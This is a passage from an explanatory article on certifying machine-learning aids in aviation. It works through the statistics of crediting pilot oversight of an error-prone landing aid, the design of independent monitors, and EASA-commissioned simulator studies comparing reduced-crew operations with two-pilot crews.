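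| EASA's Proposed Issue 3 (2026) | Scope widened to Level 3 and further techniques | The human may be remote or absent |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 (2025) | Level C for airborne systems, supervised offline learning only | Outside the scope of the first issue |

In comments to Halldale, EASA described the limits in its formal proposal. Its announcement of the third concept paper concerns the wider scope rather than those limits. EASA says there that some of the operations covered would have no human present, so pilot oversight couldn't offset machine-learning errors in them.

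The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE keeps the level C ceiling for aircraft, so an applicant can't use the standard if the hazard assessment requires a higher level. For air traffic systems on the ground, it allows one level higher than EASA's concept paper does. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August, with publication planned for June 2026.

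The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, so an applicant could complete its whole assurance process for a model without testing any pilots. EUROCAE lists a separate report on human factors with a target date of December 2026. Leaving the subject out lets the engineers finish a difficult standard sooner, and other rules still cover the crew. But the engineers and those responsible for human factors may each assume that the other group has dealt with model errors that pilots miss.

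EASA's terms of reference for its AI rulemaking list all related certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance among the documents it intends to amend. EASA could use these amendments to settle how much of a model's error rate an applicant may offset with pilot oversight, and what evidence the applicant would need.

### A landing aid that fails in haze

Suppose the landing aid silently gives wrong guidance on 1 approach in 10,000, and tests show that pilots miss 1 error in 100. If the two failures are independent, an applicant can multiply them:

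1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 approaches

Now suppose both failures happen only in haze, which affects a tenth of approaches. In haze the aid errs on 1 approach in 1,000 and pilots miss 1 error in 10:

1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 approaches

The joint rate is ten times higher, although both averages are unchanged. The aid still errs on 1 approach in 10,000 overall. If the test team plants errors evenly across all weather, pilots still miss 1 in 100, because they catch every error in clear air. But the aid makes no errors of its own in clear air, so the pilots' performance there doesn't lower the joint rate.

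| In a million approaches | Independent failures | Both fail only in haze |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the aid | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by pilots | 99 | 90 |
| Missed | 1 | 10 |

The general relationship is:

joint rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from one condition to another. Here it is 9 in a million, nine times the product of the averages. It could be negative if the aid erred mostly in bright sunshine, when pilots see the runway clearly, and the joint rate would then be lower than it would be under independence.

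Neither result would meet the target for a catastrophic condition, which is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. On two-hour flights, 1 missed error in 100,000 approaches is 5 per million flight hours, or 5,000 times the limit. The optimistic calculation gives a rate 500 times the limit. Dependence makes the result worse, but if missed errors usually caused crashes, even an independent pilot who catches 99 errors in 100 couldn't make this aid safe enough.

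In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. Across a million tests, several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, largely because some cases were difficult for everyone. A pilot and a neural network differ much more than two programs do, so their errors may overlap less, but a faint runway in haze is difficult for both to detect.

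A person's errors can also depend directly on the machine's errors. In a 2013 analysis of 50 people reading mammograms with a computer aid, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues found that the aid slightly helped most readers with the easier cancers. However, the six most discerning readers missed more of the difficult cancers with the aid than without it. Reading mammograms differs from flying, and six readers is a very small sample, but an applicant seeking to certify a landing aid would need this kind of comparison.

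### The case for counting the pilot

The pilot has information that the camera lacks. Depending on the airport, it may include a radio landing signal, satellite position, coloured lights beside the runway that show whether the aeroplane is too high or low, and advice from a colleague who has landed there before. Haze doesn't affect the radio signal or satellite position. If the crew routinely cross-checks these sources, the crew's errors may overlap very little with the network's.

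The response is also easy to choose. A pilot who sees that the guidance and the landing signal conflict doesn't have to work out which is wrong. She can go around, which is usually safe and which pilots train for regularly. The crew at Amsterdam were in a much harder position because they had to understand an obscure sensor fault before its effects made sense.

Giving pilots no credit would be inaccurate too. Even in haze, the pilots in the example catch 9 errors in 10, which prevents 90 bad outcomes in every million approaches. Giving no credit would also remove one of the applicant's reasons to make errors easy to notice. And a good aid may correct the pilots, who sometimes line up with the wrong strip of tarmac.

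### Why pilots may miss the same errors

In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco on a clear night lined up with a taxiway on which four airliners were waiting. They went around only after descending to about 60 feet. If a neural network mistook a taxiway for a runway, a pilot looking at the same lights could easily make the same mistake.

The other sources help only if the pilot consults them, and experience with the aid gives her little reason to. A pilot who makes 400 landings a year would encounter one of its errors about once in 25 years, and by then she might have seen it locate the runway correctly nearly 10,000 times. Experiments on monitoring suggest that people check an aid less when it is usually right, even when failures come every few minutes, as they did in those experiments.

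The aid also might not show that it was failing. The European Cockpit Association warned in Halldale that an AI system beyond its limits may stop answering or invent a solution without alerting the user. If it stopped answering, the blank display would at least prompt the crew to look elsewhere.

Pilots have little time to correct an error near the ground. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 12 feet per second, so an error that becomes visible at 200 feet leaves about 16 seconds before touchdown. In that time the pilot has to notice the discrepancy, accept that it is real and act.

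Explanations of the network's output could make pilot oversight less effective. For vision systems, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network. On a correct approach, the map would probably highlight the runway. If the network had identified a taxiway as the runway, the map might highlight the taxiway, and a pilot looking through haze could take this as confirmation. She would then be relying on the display for a cue she was supposed to check independently.

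These objections outweigh the case for credit when the pilot can check the aid only by looking out of the window. The case for credit is stronger when the crew has a source of information that haze doesn't affect and a procedure that requires them to compare it with the aid. Whether the pilot can offset the model's errors is therefore too broad a question, since the answer may differ between runways.

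### When credit is defensible

The calculation suggests that before counting on the pilot to catch a model's errors, an applicant would have to show that the crew has information that doesn't come from the model and remains available where the model errs. The applicant would also have to measure how often crews miss the model's real errors in the conditions where they occur, since testing with errors planted in clear weather would have given the misleading 1 in 100. Crews must also have time to act and a response that is safe even if the model was right.

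An independent conventional monitor is the obvious alternative to pilot oversight. It might compare the position estimated from the camera with satellite and inertial navigation, and alert the crew when they differ by more than a set distance. The monitor must meet the same conditions as pilot oversight, but evidence that it does is easier to obtain.

| Condition for credit | Evidence for the pilot | Evidence for a conventional monitor |
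|---|---|---|
| Separate information | Trace each cue the pilot would use, and check that it is available where the model errs | Trace the sensors, power supplies and databases |
| A miss rate for real errors | Replay recorded errors to unprepared crews, in the same weather | Replay the same errors to the monitor thousands of times |
| Enough time | Measure how many crews act before the lowest safe height for a go-around | Measure the delay before it alerts |
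| A safe response | Show that crews go around without first diagnosing the fault | Show that the flight stays safe when the guidance disappears |
| Performance that lasts | Test crews who have used an accurate aid for months | Check for hidden failures at set intervals |

The second row matters most for the size of the credit. By the rule of thumb for clean trials, 30 crews that all catch the error would support a miss rate below 1 in 10. A manufacturer could test that many crews, though it is far more than the minimum of three to five in the paper that four authorities agreed through CATA in 2022. A rate below 1 in 100 would take about 300 crews, and below 1 in 1,000 about 3,000. An applicant could therefore realistically demonstrate a tenfold reduction in risk for one type of error, but not a thousandfold reduction. Even the tenfold reduction would require crews who miss fewer than 1 error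 in 10, because if they missed 1 in 10, all 30 would catch the error only about 4 per cent of the time.

The applicant should also include the result in the calculation as a number. For each condition, such as haze, the applicant could multiply the model's error rate by the highest pilot miss rate consistent with the trials. This would be more honest than using the pilot to lower the severity grade, because an assessor could see how much of the safety depended on the crew.

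EASA expects a full and independent check before it exempts a company's internal tool from qualification. By comparison, a pilot who glances up from a display drawn by the network makes a check that is neither full nor independent.

### What a monitor can and can't add

When an applicant duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA wants a check that the independent items have uncorrelated errors. No equivalent check applies to the pilot, although haze can affect the pilot and the camera at the same time.

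Suppose the monitor misses 1 of the aid's errors in 1,000, in haze or clear air. When it works, 1 crew in 1,000 fails to go around after the alert. When it doesn't, the crew misses 1 silent error in 10, as before:

1/10,000 × (1/1,000 × 1/10 + 999/1,000 × 1/1,000) = about 1 in 9 million approaches

This is about 90 times better than relying on the pilot alone. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from crews that don't respond to the alert, so the pilot still matters. But the pilot's task has changed from noticing a rare, silent error to obeying a clear warning, which the evidence suggests people do much better. These figures are assumptions, and a rate of 1 crew in 1,000 would be impossible to prove in a simulator.

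A monitor may also allow a different assurance argument. ARP4754, the industry guideline on developing aircraft systems, allows one of two independent items to be developed to assurance level C for a catastrophic condition if the other is developed to level A. A conventional monitor could then be developed to level A and the network to level C, if EASA accepts that the restriction on reducing assurance levels applies only within the AI constituent. The pilot can't replace the monitor in this argument, because assurance levels don't apply to people.

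A monitor can also raise false alerts. If the aid errs on 1 approach in 10,000 and the monitor wrongly disagrees with it on 1 in 1,000, there will be ten false alerts for every real error, and crews may start to ignore the monitor. Widening the tolerance reduces false alerts but lets larger errors through. The monitor can also share a weakness with the aid, for instance if both use a database with the runway in the wrong place. Where satellite navigation is jammed, the camera may be most useful, but there may be nothing to compare it with.

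In some applications, engineers can check a neural network exactly. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, relies on precalculated tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can compress them, but with some loss of accuracy. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. This is possible because the original table contains the right answer for every entry. The same method wouldn't work for a network that recognizes runways, because no table covers every view of every runway.

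The first approvals of AI systems may avoid the hardest cases. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them to go to systems that warn of a runway overrun, then to systems that detect other traffic. If such a system fails to warn, the pilots still have the information they would have had without it, though they may be looking less carefully.

### Checking the assumptions in service

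An assessment that depends on the weather can go out of date even if the equipment stays the same. If an airline moved its aeroplanes to a region with haze on three approaches in ten, the joint failure rate would triple to 3 in 100,000.

EASA therefore asks applicants to decide before approval which data the system must record, and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. Operators should be able to detect when conditions drift or safety margins shrink, investigate near misses and find root causes. EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with the results. For aircraft, it proposes using candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are recurring checks that may become mandatory because the safety assessment depends on them. If the records show a weakness, the model can't learn from it in flight.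 EASA told Halldale that developers have to retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

For the landing aid, engineers could record the visibility, the network's position estimate, the position from other sensors, and what the crew did. After each flight, they could compare the two positions to find errors, including those nobody noticed on board, and count how many the pilots caught. That count would measure the crew and the machine together. In a million approaches, engineers would expect one missed error if the network and the pilots failed independently and ten if both failed in haze, so they could soon tell from the records which assumption was closer to the truth.

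But passengers would be aboard for those ten approaches. An applicant could learn much of this by first running the aid on airliners without showing its output to the crew. EASA already wants a period of overlap when training organisations adopt AI-based systems, so that they can validate performance before depending on it. A similar overlap on airliners would show where the network errs and how often, and the applicant could replay those errors to crews in a simulator. It wouldn't show how closely pilots will watch the aid after years in which it has almost always been right, so operators would have to keep measuring that for as long as they used the aid.

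## One pilot with machine support compared with two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers want to know whether one pilot with more capable automation could do work that now takes two. To get approval, an applicant would have to compare the two teams, pilots and automation together, and show an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new operation is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

Manufacturers have proposed two kinds of operation to EASA. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but during the cruise one rests while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way, perhaps with help from the ground or from a system like the virtual co-pilot in EASA's Level 2B example.

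European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can sleep in turns. Extended minimum-crew operations are meant to reduce the number of pilots on these long flights.

### What the second pilot contributes

Two pilots check each other. If one sets the wrong altitude or misreads a checklist, the other has a chance to notice. They also share the work, with one normally controlling the flight path while the other handles the radio and checklists. A lone pilot has to do both. If one of two pilots collapses, the other can land the aeroplane.

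On the airline flights that Berman observed, fewer than a fifth of the departures from procedure were corrected, so a machine could match a second pilot without catching every error. But an applicant would need to know how many errors a second pilot catches, and which kinds.

### The comparison that EASA commissioned

EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, NLR, with simulator trials by its German counterpart, DLR. In *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, Roelen (2023) took today's two-pilot operation as the baseline and listed 26 situations that can arise in cruise, from a routine radio call to an engine failure. He drew each as a branching sequence of events and graded the outcomes by the severity classes in 25.1309. The plan was to give each branch a probability and calculate the risk of every outcome.

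In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compare the two operations in words rather than numbers. They repeatedly find that the lone pilot has nobody to cross-check a decision, and that equivalent safety would require a system or procedure to do it instead. They don't separately assess unreliable air data, which was on the original list and is how the emergency on Air France 447 began.

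The manufacturers told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems to support the lone pilot but gave no details, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. Single-pilot operations (SiPOs) received even less attention. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) goes no further than a preliminary identification of safety risks.

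### Nine crews over the Atlantic

The larger simulator trial took place in Munich in September 2024 (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). Nine crews each made two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain always rested, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone.

The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar until their colleague called them back. After the call, they had to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions. This delay represented recovery from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

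On one flight, a passenger fell ill. The cabin crew called four times to report that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, then in urgent need of a hospital. Meanwhile, the weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to divert. On the other flight, a hydraulic system overheated, and the procedure required calling the captain. As he sat down, a second hydraulic system failed.

Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The lone pilots' median rating was 3.0 during the medical problem and 7.9 during the hydraulic failures. In the hydraulic scenario, ratings covered the whole scale, with two pilots giving 10 and two giving 0. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because another alert sounded.

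In 8 of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain returned and finished the 15-minute wait. Crews later changed four of those choices. One pilot picked Lisbon without noticing it was closed, and realised his mistake while briefing the captain. This seems to be good evidence for a second pilot, but a returning captain in another crew also chose Lisbon at first because he had missed the notice about it.

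Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 flights, by entering data or joining in decisions, and several pilots called it artificial. A captain responsible for the aeroplane will find it hard not to help a busy colleague, so it would be unwise for a safety assessment to rely on the rule.

Pilots also found it hard to decide when to wake the captain. During the medical problem, four called him after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a diversion was unavoidable. Those who called early tended to have less to do later. But pilots said that on a real flight they would feel pressure not to wake a captain unnecessarily.

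### Five crews on very little sleep

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe the second trial in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*. This time the captain flew an Airbus A320 simulator while the first officer actually slept in his cockpit seat, wearing electrodes on his face. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews twice each, but only five crews volunteered, and each came once. The crews arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep.

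For two crews, the rest period lasted the full two and a half hours, and an engine fire started 40 minutes later. For the other three, news of an airport closure ended the rest after 67 minutes, and the fire started three minutes later. The recently woken crews released the first extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 minute for the others. They also took longer to clear the warning (6.1 minutes compared with 2.3), mostly because of one slow crew, but clearing it was not urgent.

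The crews took urgent actions at nearly the same speed. However, one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs. The woken pilots whose sleep was recorded had also been in light sleep. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably affect them more.

The pilot who stayed awake may have been the greater worry. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The trial was hard on the pilots because they had started the day short of sleep and couldn't use coffee or food to stay alert. But long-haul pilots do fly tired, and they would have nobody to talk to while their colleague slept.

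Neither trial included crews who faced the same events with both pilots at the controls throughout. The A320 researchers acknowledged that, without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether flying alone caused the captains' fatigue. The A350 trial has a similar gap. Half of the lone pilots' early diversion choices changed after discussion, but two pilots sitting together also change their minds.

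### NASA's three-way comparison

In an experiment with the FAA, NASA compared two pilots, a reduced crew and a single pilot. Eighteen US airline crews spent two days in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, dealing with normal flying and six kinds of failure. Randall Bailey and colleagues reported in 2017 that single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and that ratings of safety and performance were significantly worse. The pilots still overcame the failures in all three arrangements.

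That last result gives some support to single-pilot flight, but eighteen successes in handling a given malfunction would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 15 per cent. The experiment also used a present-day cockpit, so it measured the effect of removing a pilot without adding the machine support that is supposed to compensate.

Another NASA team, Joel Lachter and colleagues (2014), studied whether the second pilot could help from somewhere else. They had pairs of pilots fly simulated flights side by side and in separate rooms. The pilots managed in both arrangements but preferred to sit together, and when apart they sometimes lost track of what the other was doing. A helper on the ground could share the work and offer a second opinion, but would not see the pilot reach for the wrong switch.

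### What a machine could take over

Rutten and colleagues expect aircraft systems to take over some of the second pilot's tasks. The table combines their assessment with suggestions from pilots in the A350 trial.

| Situation | What a machine could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft on a collision course | Fly the avoidance manoeuvre | A surprised pilot with no colleague to help make sense of it |
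| Loss of cabin pressure | Start an emergency descent | Getting masks on both pilots, one of them asleep |
| System failure with a clear alert | Guide the pilot through each step and calculate the landing distance | Weighing a longer runway against a longer flight |
| Wrong switch or entry | Check predictable actions before they take effect | Checking decisions that have no set answer |
| Wrong data without an alert, such as a faked satellite position | Compare the sources that designers have provided | Noticing errors they did not foresee |
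| Collapse of the lone pilot | Keep the aeroplane stable and wake the other pilot | Recognising confusion or drowsiness |

Machines do best when engineers can specify the right response in advance. Even then, a second person may need to do something physical. After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot has to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

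Incapacitation is hard for a machine to detect. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, even though they could see odd behaviour and ask about it. Cameras can measure drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and poor light may interfere, and pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time in cruise. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as long as the pilots took in the simulation. A cargo flight may also have no cabin crew.

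The researchers put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. If that is a rate per flight hour, and if a failure to hand over control would be catastrophic, the highest acceptable failure rate for the handover is:

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 1 in 1,000

The handover includes detecting the collapse, waking the other pilot and getting that pilot fit to fly. The calculation is pessimistic, because an aeroplane on autopilot can usually keep flying until the other pilot is ready. It is more realistic when a pilot collapses during another emergency. Neither simulator trial included an incapacitated pilot, although an FAA representative asked at an EASA workshop whether the research into normal operations covered such events, according to the minutes.

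Toilet breaks are a problem too. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, less than the two and a half hours assumed for flying alone. A pilot who can't wait must wake a colleague, who may be groggy for up to 35 minutes. During that time nobody fully fit is at the controls, and no automation under discussion removes the need for the break.

### What EASA concluded and did next

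The final report concludes that equivalent safety between extended minimum-crew operations and normal two-pilot flight "can currently not be demonstrated". The main reasons are incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physiological needs.

This is a weaker claim than saying that the new operation is less safe. The researchers had no probabilities, no two-pilot control flights and no details of the manufacturers' new systems, so they could hardly have shown that the two operations were equally safe even if they were. But an applicant has to prove that they are, and uncertainty is a good reason to keep the second pilot.

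EASA accepted the conclusion "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference", and said it would need new technology and further research before exploring the idea again. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* reported the decision on 20 June 2025. Dubois's *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate* presents the report as a sign that EASA has changed its mind, but EASA says it expected the result.

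In its rulemaking plan for 2025, EASA turned to advanced flight decks for two-pilot crews. Its "Smart Cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and guard against security threats. EASA may consider smaller crews in the longer term if such systems prove beneficial on normal two-pilot flights. This order seems sensible, since two-pilot crews gain from the equipment even if EASA never approves smaller ones.

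### Who wants fewer pilots, and who doesn't

Manufacturers argue that today's automation already lets one pilot manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the second pilot's absence. Pilots in the A350 trial partly agreed. They found the hydraulic failures manageable because the autopilot kept working and the checklists were clear, though they expected much more trouble in older aircraft.

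The commercial case depends on how long pilots are allowed to work. Assuming that limits on duty time would stay the same, the researchers expected new costs and no economic benefit. The idea could save money if regulators allowed longer duty periods because pilots rest during the flight. But waking the resting pilot might then leave the crew without enough legal hours to reach the destination, a problem that pilots in both trials raised. A lone pilot would therefore have a strong reason not to call for help.

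The European Cockpit Association objects to removing highly qualified people from the flight deck and warns against putting economic gains first. It also wants new technology to improve safety, because air traffic is growing. If flights double and the accident rate stays the same, accidents double. According to FLYER, the association believes the idea of flying airliners with one pilot has stalled, at least for now.

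### Which two pilots?

"As safe as two pilots" isn't a precise standard, because some two-pilot crews are safer than others. Suppose well-rested crews mishandle a certain failure 1 time in 100, average crews 1 in 50, and tired or minimally qualified crews 1 in 20. A lone pilot with machine support who mishandles it 1 time in 30 would be safer than the tired or minimally qualified crews but less safe than the other two groups.

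A manufacturer could reasonably argue for using a minimally qualified crew as the baseline, since the law already allows such a crew to fly. A pilots' union could reply that few passengers fly with two pilots who are both at the minimum, and that a weak pilot often has a strong partner. The fairest method is for the applicant to test a tired pilot alone against a tired crew, and an inexperienced pilot alone against a crew that includes someone equally inexperienced.

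The two European trials sampled quite different pilots, and neither group represents a typical crew under normal conditions. The pilots who flew alone in the A350 had between 3,200 and 15,000 flying hours, so the trial provides little evidence about newly qualified first officers. The A320 crews were short of sleep.

The baseline also depends on what crews do now. European guidance already lets one pilot in a two-pilot crew nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies alone. A longer period alone is therefore a smaller step than it first appears. But if the aim is to run long flights with fewer pilots, the standard is much harder to match, because those flights now carry three or four pilots and keep two awake at the controls while the others rest in bunks.

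Averages can conceal a different problem. In this invented example, the two teams mishandle the same number of events:

| In a million flights | Two pilots | One pilot with machine support |
|---|---|---|
| Routine problems mishandled, out of 10,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Grave emergencies mishandled, out of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Total mishandled | 11 | 11 |

The machine prevents two routine mistakes, but the lone pilot mishandles two more emergencies. If only the mishandled emergencies kill people, fatal accidents triple. An applicant should therefore have to show equivalence separately for emergencies, where there is the least evidence, and for each phase of flight. Extra rest might make pilots more alert for landing, which could offset some added risk in cruise, but the researchers couldn't tell whether crews would arrive better rested.

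New equipment changes the baseline again. Imagine a cross-checking system on ordinary two-pilot flights, where engineers record 1,000 errors by the pilot who is flying. The second pilot catches 180 and the machine catches 250, including 60 that both catch. One pilot with the machine would catch more errors than two pilots do today, 250 against 180. But two pilots with the machine would catch:

180 + 250 − 60 = 370

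One pilot with machine support meets the standard set by today's crew, but not the standard set by two pilots with the same equipment. Manufacturers and EASA use the first standard when they refer to today's level of safety. The European Cockpit Association's demand for improvement suggests the second. EASA plans to try the technology with two pilots first, which could provide real figures for this calculation but would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.
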